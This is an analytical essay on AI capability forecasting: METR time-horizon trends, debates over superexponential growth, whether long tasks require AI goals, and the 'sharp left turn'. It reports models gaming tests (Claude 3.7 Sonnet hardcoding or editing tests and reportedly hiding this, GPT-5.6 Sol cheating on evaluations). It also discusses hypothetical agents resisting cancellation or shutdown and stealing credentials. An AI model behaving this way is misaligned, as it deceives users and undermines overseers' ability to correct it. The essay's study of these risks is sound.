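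The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less additional progress than the one before, because very short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge, while an improvement in planning helps with every long task at once. An AI has to learn many unrelated things to get from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but it could get from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly by continuing to use skills it already had. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, expects the effect to become substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He bases this on his own programming experience, which he does not consider strong evidence.

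The expectation of faster-than-exponential growth is largely an intuition about agency. It holds if a language model learns planning and error correction as general skills that it can apply to any project. If the model instead learns separate habits for each kind of project, the intuition fails, because longer or less familiar projects would require new habits.

Hilton doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. To finish a ten-million-year project, someone would have to combine the results of ten intricate million-year projects, which is harder than completing the ten separately. He compares the argument for faster-than-exponential growth to a prediction that chess programs will be easier to improve from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, because by then they will have mastered tactics. Chess programs have not become easier to improve in this way.

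Lifland replied that 3400 is far above any human player, while he was talking about matching the best people. In his view, anyone who could make steady progress on a problem for a million years would need to learn almost nothing new to continue for ten million. He admitted that he was largely restating an intuition. Neither of them had evidence about tasks anywhere near that long. Their disagreement matters most for tasks that take weeks to years, and their examples provide little evidence about those.

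The intuition is appealing partly because it fits people's careers. Employers often use a week's trial to decide whether to hire someone for years, because people who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AI systems can already pass many such trials, but they can do far fewer of the jobs. Similarly, a short intelligence test predicts a person's later career somewhat, but it predicts very little about an AI's economic value. METR's day-long tasks look more like a work trial than a day in the job, so a long horizon on them is weak evidence that an AI could keep working for months.

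A defender of faster-than-exponential growth can answer that an AI able to do weeks of real work could probably do years of it with slight changes, by completing one stretch after another. I find this as plausible as the human analogy behind it. Even if it is right, by the time an AI can do weeks of real work, its horizon on METR's tidier tasks might already be several months, so the acceleration would come later than METR's graph seemed to indicate. It might also come first inside AI companies, where the field moves so fast that few projects last longer than a year.

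Doublings could even get harder. The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, points out that an amateur can do many week-long programming jobs by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience. People have also written far more about how to do short jobs, which gives language models more to learn from. Hilton adds that in reinforcement learning, if tasks are twice as long, the same amount of computing gives a model half as many results to learn from, so doubling the horizon should take about twice as much computing. If computing then grows exponentially, so does the horizon. He acknowledges the somewhat speculative assumption that tasks that are long for people are also long for AI.

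METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. AIs have already passed the easy doublings, and the later ones do not appear to get progressively easier. Lifland expects that effect on tasks longer than nearly all of those in the study, so the results neither support nor refute his view.

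### The parameter d

The AI Futures Project expresses the disagreement as a single number, d, which is the difficulty of each doubling relative to the last. It measures difficulty in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the first doubling requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude, the second requires dτ and the third d²τ. When d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with these inputs. When d is above 1, it grows more slowly than that. When d is below 1, the requirements shrink quickly enough that infinitely many doublings need only a finite total:

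τ + dτ + d²τ + … = τ / (1 − d).

The group has preferred a value of about 0.92 for d. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. METR gives a range of 2028 to 2050 for the first AI that can automate coding, depending on d alone, and warns that there is little data for estimating d.

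A simplified version in calendar time shows why there is so little. The horizon starts at 16 hours, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Unlike the AI Futures model, this version leaves out changes in the growth of computing and any help AI gives to research.

| | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon after 6 months | 45 hours | 46 hours | 47 hours |
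| Horizon after 12 months | 128 hours | 157 hours | 205 hours |
| Horizon after 24 months | 1,024 hours | about 3,700 hours | about 290,000 hours |
| Time to reach one work-year (2,000 hours, seven doublings) | 28 months | 22 months | 18 months |
| Time to reach infinity | never | 50 months | 27 months |

The highest curve is only 5% above the lowest after six months and 60% above it after a year. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range, so a year of such imprecise measurements would not show which curve was right. The difference would be obvious after two years, but if d were 0.85, the horizon would by then be about 147 years of work and would become infinite less than three months later. Anyone who needs to prepare for the steepest curve therefore can't wait for the data to confirm it.

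### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. The team used this model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The version titotal critiqued was earlier than the one with d = 0.92, and it put about 45% of its weight on a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

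titotal noticed that the date of infinity did not depend on the starting horizon. In the formula above, the total depends only on τ and d. A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as a model with a horizon of 15 minutes, provided that their first doublings took equally long. This looks absurd, since one of the two models can do almost nothing.

The AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. In the simplified version with d = 0.92, an AI that starts at one hour is four doublings behind one that starts at 16 hours. Its first doubling should therefore take 4 / 0.92⁴, or about 5.6 months, and its horizon reaches infinity after about 70 months instead of 50. The reply removes the absurdity, but it also makes the forecast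 depend heavily on the current doubling time, which is one of the harder things to measure.

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's early results. Both had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. The AI Futures Project agreed that the data allowed many different curves. It also accepted that its code contained a mistake, which had made the model imply that AI research ran slower in 2022 than it would have with no AI assistance at all.

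Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with some smaller changes, moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more weight than 45%. It said it based this on the arguments about infinite horizons and general skills, and did not consider the recent speed-up in METR's data strong evidence. It defended publishing an imperfect model by arguing that people have to make plans that depend on when AGI arrives, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of modelling, but the value of d, the most influential number in the model, still comes mainly from intuition.

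### What the measurements show

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. But METR's estimates of the doubling time have been shorter for more recent periods.

| Models released | Doubling time | Estimate |
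|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | original tasks, March 2025 |
| 2024 to early 2025 | about 3.5 months | original tasks, March 2025 |
| since 2019 | 196 days | updated tasks, January 2026 |
| since 2023 | 165 days | original tasks, January 2026 |
| since 2023 | 131 days | updated tasks, January 2026 |
| since 2024 | 89 days | updated tasks, January 2026 |

This pattern could come from superexponential growth, or from a single switch around 2024 from a slower exponential to a faster one.

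The table also shows that the measured growth rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain. A statistician who works with METR wrote in response to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks. METR guessed the lengths of the rest, and where it could check similar guesses, only about 60% were reportedly within a factor of three of the real time. If METR has overestimated how long these tasks take, it has also overestimated the horizons of the newest models, which are the only ones that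 complete many of them. METR acknowledges that it could therefore have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Still, some of the acceleration is probably real. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. It then rose 18-fold in 14 months, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The first increase took place mostly in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The second was faster even though it covered harder tasks. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 5 hours, the low end of its interval, the horizon would still have doubled faster in the second period.

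*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested the shape of the curve more formally, with a statistical model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Four kinds of growth fitted METR's updated results about equally well: exponential, two kinds of superexponential, and growth that levels off. The exponential curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months and reached a horizon of one month around September 2028, while the simplest superexponential curve reached it around November 2027. They reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively. The analysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data barely changed the date assumed at the start.

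Newer reports do not settle whether growth is faster than exponential. According to Newsroom America, METR's graph before its November 2026 update showed a doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If January's 89-day doubling time had been the start of a curve with d = 0.92, it should have fallen to about two months by November, but nobody appears to have measured one that short. However, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours for much of the year, and Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of the November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

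### Growth without agency

Several explanations for the acceleration do not require models to have become more like human agents. One is that companies now release models sooner after training them. By some accounts, OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its initial training ended, whereas companies have since waited as little as a month. Suppose a company finishes two models a year apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The release dates are only six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. The original AI Futures write-up had treated shorter delays as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but Lifland agreed to remove the point after titotal raised this objection.

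Hilton attributes the faster trend mainly to reinforcement learning. Developers first applied it to reasoning models on a small scale, so they could increase the computing they used for it very quickly. Once it costs about as much as the rest of training, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and progress should return to something closer to the older rate. Another technique might then produce another burst, but the size of the present one doesn't help predict when. He therefore suggests using the past year's trend to forecast one year ahead and the past five years' trend to forecast five years ahead, with wide margins of error.

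This explanation is compatible with growing agency but doesn't require it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may well teach models to persist and change course, but it could also lengthen time horizons by teaching them more about programming or making each step more accurate. On Hilton's account, the effect fades either way. If the general-skills argument is right, progress on long tasks will instead keep accelerating as the skills improve.

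AI-assisted research could also make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. In 2025, Hilton considered its effect too small to show in METR's graph. That is less clear now. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 claimed AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, growth could accelerate even at d = 1, because the company would do the same amount of research in half the time. The AI would have to be useful to researchers, but they could still choose its goals and check its work.

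Faster research and higher spending should speed up progress on short and long tasks alike, while general agency skills should speed it up mainly on long ones. A forecaster could try to distinguish these causes by comparing how quickly models improve at ten-minute and ten-day tasks, though METR's older tasks included too few long ones for this comparison to be very informative.

Progress in mathematics has given Hilton a reason to reconsider. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, observed that AI went from solving problems that take a mathematician about five seconds to ones that take about a minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a tenfold increase each year. From that trend, he guessed that AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, in 2028. By his account, AI solved one much sooner. Hilton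 wrote that if a careful study confirmed that horizons in mathematics had grown superexponentially, it would be substantial evidence against his argument.

Such a study would have to correct for selection, because people hear about the open problems that AI solves but seldom about those it doesn't. It would also have to account for how much computing each solution used. A broader index of mathematical ability showed no clear acceleration, except perhaps with GPT-6 Astra. Even a confirmed result would only partly support the general-skills argument. In formal mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so developers can train models on it with little human help. Rapid progress there may come from that advantage rather than from skills that carry over to running a business.

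### Slower growth where agency matters most

Cole Wyeth drew nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's data in 2025. He argued that language models were good at knowing things and fairly good at reasoning, but very bad at getting things done. He said that a Claude model had run a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would have, and that he knew of no language model that had finished a Pokémon game without people adjusting its scaffold along the way. He noted that horizons were growing in many fields, but that fields demanding more agency were years behind, and that self-driving, which seemed to him to demand the most, was also improving much more slowly. He reasoned that if a system's overall agency is limited by the first thing it can't do at all, that agency is probably growing more slowly than exponentially. He offered to bet on this against the *AI 2027* team.

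Part of the lag Wyeth described has other explanations. Pokémon requires a model to interpret pictures, and METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, which it attributes partly to poor perception. Developers had also only recently begun to train models on tasks that require long series of actions, so the models' early failures may have reflected a lack of training. METR also found that horizons differed greatly between fields but followed similar exponential trends. That supports Wyeth's view that models are further behind in some fields, but not his view that they are generally catching up more slowly there.

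Newer evidence from ordinary work is more favourable to him. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. Work inside a company is less tidy than METR's tasks and more often requires someone to decide what needs doing, so slower growth is roughly what one would expect if agency were the bottleneck. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved. That would have kept the success rate at each task length low even if the models were quickly getting better at any particular task.

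## Does doing long tasks well require having goals of one's own?

Two of the curves that fit METR's data reach a time horizon of one month in late 2027 or in 2028. Suppose they are right, and a shop owner gives a language-model agent a month-long software project: moving all card payments to a new payment company by the 30th without charging anyone twice. In the first week, the agent finds that the new company's test service can't handle refunds. In the second, the company changes the commands its service accepts. In the third, the agent discovers that old invoices were rounded in two different ways. If the agent moves the payments despite these problems, it is natural to say that it wanted to move them.

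Nate Soares argued in 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that language models' apparent lack of wants and their poor performance on long tasks were "more-or-less the same fact". He was responding to people who had begun to point out that the models did not seem to want anything, and to ask when those who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds.

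He used "want" in what he called the behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to talk that way if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares links wants to long tasks because nobody can write out a long plan in advance. If the payment project contains 20 surprises and each can turn out in three ways, a complete plan has to cover 3²⁰ cases, or about 3.5 billion. Whatever carries out the project therefore has to keep reassessing the situation and working out the next step. If its aim changed with each surprise, it would seldom finish anything.

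*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some early evidence for the link. It compares models' scores on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A test of adaptability borrowed from developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect this, but stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that the software problems require adaptability.

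### Assigned goals and lasting goals

At most, the argument shows that the agent will keep pursuing its assigned goal of moving the payments for as long as the project runs. It doesn't show that the agent has a lasting goal, which is one that a system brings to every task, no matter who assigns it.

If the owner decides on day 20 to stay with the old payment company, an agent with only the assigned goal will stop, and it will undo its work just as skilfully if the owner asks. An agent with a lasting goal that the cancellation frustrates might instead argue, delay or carry on in secret.

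Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a similar test in the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. If a system is good at working out which action would best achieve X, one can test whether it wants X by asking it how to achieve Y and seeing whether it still favours X. If it doesn't, the user can change what it wants by changing the prompt, and the usual arguments about dangerous AI don't apply, because they assume that people can't control what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument relied on two meanings of "want". In the weak sense, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, but a system would undermine its developers' tests only if it wanted something in a stronger sense.

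Soares uses two further claims to try to get from the weak sense to the strong one. The first is that training a system to pursue a goal need not give it that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and eventually invented birth control. The second is that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

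Both claims may be true, but neither follows from the length of the task. Whether a shutdown is an obstacle depends on the agent's goal. The owner's change of mind gets in the way of an agent whose goal is for the payments to move, while an agent whose goal is to do what the owner currently wants would act on it. A later reviewer of the post wrote that people can want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and can put integrity first when the two conflict. The reviewer added that a want might not carry over to situations unlike those in training, and that people could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals alone.

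Assigned goals can still cause trouble while they last. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. The first claim holds for month-long goals as well as permanent ones. An administrator's password would make the payment project easier, so an agent whose goal disappears on the 30th could still have a reason to steal one on the 20th.

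Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended Soares in the comments, said that language models with a suitable prompt and scaffold already want things to some degree. He thought that whether people can see and control those wants is a separate question that should come later. His position is consistent, but a forecaster can use it to predict only that an AI able to finish long projects will keep working on them, not what the AI will do when a project ends.

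Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, again defines wanting as steering reliably toward certain outcomes, with or without human-like feelings. A response to the book, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), questions the step in which the book reasons about AI as though it had preferences. It does not dispute the later claim that an AI determined to destroy humanity could do it.

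### Could a system do research without weighing consequences?

Thane Ruthenis, who compared language models to Taylor polynomials, made a stronger claim in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. The classic arguments for catastrophe concern systems that, like people, choose actions for their consequences and can plot in private.
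2. Research without human help requires choosing actions for their consequences. A researcher has to notice a gap in their knowledge, devise a way to fill it, carry that out and start again from the result.
3. Language models trained as they were in 2023 don't choose in this way, but respond to situations with learned habits.
4. Whatever would let a system do such research would also let it plot against people.

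Ruthenis concluded that developers could make these models a thousand times larger without producing either an agent or an outstanding scientific discovery, and that removing the limit on what the models could do would also remove what made them safe. In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis denied that a system could automate all research without being able to reason about consequences.

One critic agreed with that denial, as long as it referred to the whole system. A language-model agent might weigh consequences only in the text it writes, and never within the single computation that produces one token. People can read that text, so if a system has to write down its plans in order to make them, it can hardly plot in private, and the fourth premise fails. The critic thought it about 15% likely that AI would automate research and development through agents of this kind, and another commenter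 thought it much more likely.

The second premise would fail if a system did months of original research by habit, with no sign in its text or internal activity that it ever compared outcomes. Evidence that ordinary language models look ahead would count against the third, and there is a little already, since Arghal and colleagues found traces of a rough plan inside a small model. A reviewer of Ruthenis's essay also points out that the text a model learns to predict is full of people's decisions, so a model might acquire agency by learning to predict it well. The fourth premise would fail, and forecasters would learn the most, if a system did the whole cycle of research for whatever purpose it was given and stopped when told to.

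Discoveries by today's models would not refute Ruthenis's prediction, because it covered only models trained as they were in 2023, and developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning since then. The review had already criticized the prediction for being unclear about which kinds of further training it covered. A claim that exempts every later change in training is very hard to refute, though it could still be right about the systems it covers.

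Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. Another commenter offered an example that Soares had given elsewhere. In it, developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. The model would pass if it thought of an indirect answer, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This would be impressive original thinking, but a model could do it without caring what superintelligent machines do.

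### Where the persistence could come from

Many people have written down how they moved software from one service to another. A typical guide recommends running the old and new services side by side, comparing the totals each day, moving a few customers first and keeping a way to switch back. A model that has learned this procedure will get past many obstacles, because the procedure includes what to do when the totals disagree. The model would seem persistent because it learned from persistent people. Christiano said something similar about Soares's example of a long series of novels with foreshadowing, which a writer can produce by deciding what will happen and then planting the hints.

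An agent probably can't do a whole month's work just by following learned procedures. If the new payment company goes bankrupt on day 25, few guides will cover it, and an agent that was only following steps would stall. To look for a third company, the agent has to remember what the project was for, but that purpose is the owner's, and the owner has written it down.

The goal may therefore be stored in the prompt. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which apply in every context, from the narrow targets of digital systems, which depend on context. He remarks that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. That is true, but it is weak evidence about goals, because a timer that called the model every hour would end the idleness without giving the model any new goals.

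Better evidence comes from how easily people can redirect the models. On day 31, the same weights could start moving another shop's payments in the opposite direction, presumably just as well. Language models take on opposing tasks for different customers all the time, so they are very unlikely to have lasting goals about anything as specific as payment companies. They could still have lasting goals that fit either job, such as getting a high score.

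The scaffold can also supply persistence. One commenter on Soares's post expected most real-world agency to come from a loop that prompts the model to plan, criticize the plan, carry it out, summarize the results and begin again. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, compared the model in such a loop to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run. In the payment project, the scaffold would give the model the owner's instructions and the latest notes each morning and prompt it to do a day's work. A person could rate each hour of work separately and train the model on those ratings. The model might then aim only at work that looks good to the rater, while the project as a whole moved toward the owner's goal.

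A defender of Soares can reply that the whole system still wants the payments moved, and in his sense of "wants", it does. But the owner can edit the file that contains this goal, so it is much easier to control than a goal in the weights. It is less clear that a system built this way would be as good at the job, because a rater who looks at one hour at a time may approve a shortcut on day 3 that ruins the whole job on day 28.

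If models can plan well without having goals, that also creates a risk. People once expected early goal-seeking AI to be clumsy, so that they would see its failures before it became dangerous. A "planning overhang" would remove that warning, because a crude program with a fixed goal could send the goal to a language model each day and receive a competent plan. If models went from slightly worse than people at planning to slightly better, such a program would benefit more than people would, since people could already plan at about that level. This worry assumes that a model can plan well for an aim it doesn't share, so it depends on Soares being wrong, at least about the planning part of long tasks.

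Eric Drexler gives a more general reason why a capable system might not have goals of its own. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) used the AI systems of the time to rethink expectations based on human thinking. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he argues that evolution selects whole organisms that have to survive, so everything an animal can do serves its survival and reproduction. Training selects weights for how well they do on tasks, and the score doesn't depend on whether a particular system continues to exist. He calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. For large projects, he proposes that some models draft alternative plans, people choose between them, other models carry out pieces with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. He accepts that models also learn to imitate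 the ambitions of the people in their training text, but expects these learned patterns to depend on context and to be easier to change than an animal's drives.

### Lasting goals from training

Christiano thought that AI would come to want things, but for a different reason from Soares's. In his view, a system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training, so the variety of the training matters more than the length of the tasks. If developers train a model on payment software, chess and medical questions, aiming for a good score helps with all three, while a goal about payments would not help with chess.

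Drexler objects that a reward only adjusts the weights, and that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This is a good reason to doubt that a model will seek out opportunities to earn rewards, but a model could still pursue the score whenever there is one.

Some models do seem to have goals of their own. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally wrote code that returned exactly the values the tests expected, or changed the tests, instead of solving the problem. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of the book's supplement, users said that the model sometimes hid this code in other files. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated in METR's tests. This happened on many different tasks without users asking for it, so the aim did not come from a particular prompt. It could be a habit that appears only when there is a test to pass, since neither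 case shows a model pursuing a score after a task has ended. But the cheating is better evidence of something like a lasting goal than success on long tasks is. If a model cheated this way while working for the owner of the shop, the owner might see every test pass on day 29 and find on day 30 that customers were paying twice.

Greenblatt had limited his argument to allow for this. He said that the scaffold and the prompt would stop being the main source of goals if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from it. Developers have since done a great deal of reinforcement learning, but nobody seems to have measured how much of a current agent's power comes from it rather than from imitating people.

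Some people have tried to derive goal-seeking from what they call coherence theorems, mathematical results about choices that leave the chooser worse off by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap, and could end up with the original item and less money. People usually conclude that a capable AI will avoid such losses and so will act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that this conclusion is almost empty, because some utility function fits any behaviour. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches and 0 to every other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the theorems establish even this conclusion. Imagine an agent with no preference between a job in Rome and a job in Paris, and still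 none if the Paris job pays €1,000 more. It might swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the worse-paid Paris job, and so lose €1,000. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Nobody can then exploit it, although no single utility function describes its preferences. Training might still produce goal-seekers, but the need to avoid exploitable choices doesn't guarantee it.

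A system with lasting goals need not pursue them without limit. Many human drives switch on when something runs low and switch off when there is enough. A landlord who lets a flat to pay for food and comfort, for example, might stop if he had plenty of both. An AI with drives like these would be easier to predict than one that always wanted more, because people could work out when its needs would conflict with theirs. Defenders of the classic view answer that such an AI would not achieve much, and that crude trial-and-error training that produces great skill would tend to produce ambition too. This answer is an intuition about agents, and it needs evidence from trained systems.

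### Why companies turn tools into agents

Drexler says his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some design does not. He is right if the question is whether long tasks require lasting goals, but a forecast also depends on which designs companies will choose.

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the user decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that such a "tool" could be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that people would turn such tools into agents because agents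 are worth more. Drivers ultimately want to reach their destination without driving, and directions alone don't let them do that.

Human approval also limits speed. If people's checks take up a fraction h of a job's time, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/h times faster. Suppose the payment project takes 20 working days, and the owner spends two of them approving changes. Even an infinitely fast tool would make the project only ten times faster, and a competitor that skipped the approvals would not have this limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program but still improved on it by choosing among its suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, games were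 increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong move.

Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose actions can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. It can also choose only to give advice, so once it has enough experience to know when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a pure tool might recommend being made into an agent. If the owner asks for the best way to move the payments using the shop's resources, the AI is one of those resources, and the best plan may begin by giving it access to the payment system.

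The history of language models only partly fits Gwern's argument. They acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, which involves no action, and some of Gwern's critics expect that kind of training to remain the main source of ability. Later reasoning models, which vary how long they think, are closer to what Gwern described. But a system that chooses its own training examples is very different from one that runs a business unsupervised, and many of the actions on Gwern's list are about as harmless as choosing training examples.

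The economic prediction has done better. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google both promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. How people use the products is stronger evidence than these announcements, which mainly show what companies hoped to sell. OpenAI's research staff give coding agents tasks that would take a person several hours, even though the agents fail at more than half of them, so the agents must be very useful when they succeed.

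All of these products start work only when someone assigns them a goal, as one would expect if customers were driving the change. The shop's owner will pay for an agent that keeps working when the payment company changes its commands, but not for one that has its own plans for the payments. Customers may still introduce lasting goals by assigning open-ended tasks. An agent told to keep the shop's payments working has that goal until the owner cancels it. Anthropic has already tried having a Claude model run a vending-machine business.

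## Will capabilities generalize while alignment does not?

Someone who tells an agent to keep a shop's payments working needs to know that it will stop when told to. Its developers can train it to stop and confirm in a thousand tests that it does. Nate Soares expects such training to hold only while AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system becomes able to do things far beyond anything in its training, but the habits that made it safe do not carry over.

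### Soares's argument

Soares made the argument in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*, a post he was not very happy with but considered "better than nothing". It has roughly five steps:

1. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
2. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as one set of rules covers adding apples and adding money. General competence is therefore an "attractor". A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever someone drops it, and an AI with enough training of almost any kind will end up generally competent. It can then master fields that its training never covered.
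3. What the AI uses this competence for is a free parameter. A good map is as useful to a bank robber as to an ambulance driver.
4. Nothing pulls the AI's aims toward what its developers want as strongly as its tasks pull it toward competence.
5. An AI can achieve almost any aim better if it keeps running. Once it is competent enough to act on this, its training to accept shutdown gives way, and so do similar constraints.

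Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact. It also answers moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to generalize. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely. The AI retains that lesson because accurate beliefs help with everything, but not the lesson about letting people remove it, because removal would interfere with whatever it is aiming at.

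None of this requires an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that people cannot rewire their own brains, yet they still outstrip every other animal. He also uses humans to answer people who expect progress to be too smooth for any single AI to get far ahead. Humans, he replies, broke sharply with earlier trends by building machines that fly faster and higher than any animal and carry more.

He also said in advance which evidence he would discount. He expected AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, and thought this would create a false sense of security. He didn't think a language model that answers moral questions as well as other questions was much evidence either way. Two things could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his picture, or AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He could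 not specify the thresholds and only hoped to recognize them. He admitted that people who doubted him were therefore likely to go on doubting until it was too late.

### The analogy with evolution

Soares's main evidence that alignment does not generalize along with capabilities is human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and both habits left them with more descendants. No ape could have reasoned that it should eat in order to spread its genes. Humans can, but that did not become their reason for eating and mating. They still enjoy both, and they invented contraceptives that let them have sex without having children. Soares observes that many clever people want more accurate beliefs, but hardly anyone wants to replace the pleasure of a good meal with a calculation of genetic fitness.

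The example is less clear than it looks. Cannell (2023) notes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods. If contraception is that old, the human population grew into the billions despite it. People still have children and mostly want them, although birth rates in most countries are now too low to keep the population steady. Someone who judged evolution's "alignment" by the number of living humans would call it a success.

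Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, finds the usual analogy to evolution poor and replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to spread their genes. She can't install that aim directly, so she gives them drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, and checks that they behave well in the Africa of the time. When she comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. If people replaced their DNA with some sturdier molecule, she might think her plan had succeeded or failed completely, depending on exactly what she wanted, yet either aim would have led her to design the same humans. Byrnes concludes only that she would be surprised. This conclusion is more modest than Soares's and easier to defend, because a designer who tests a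 system in one environment should expect surprises once the system has built itself a different one.

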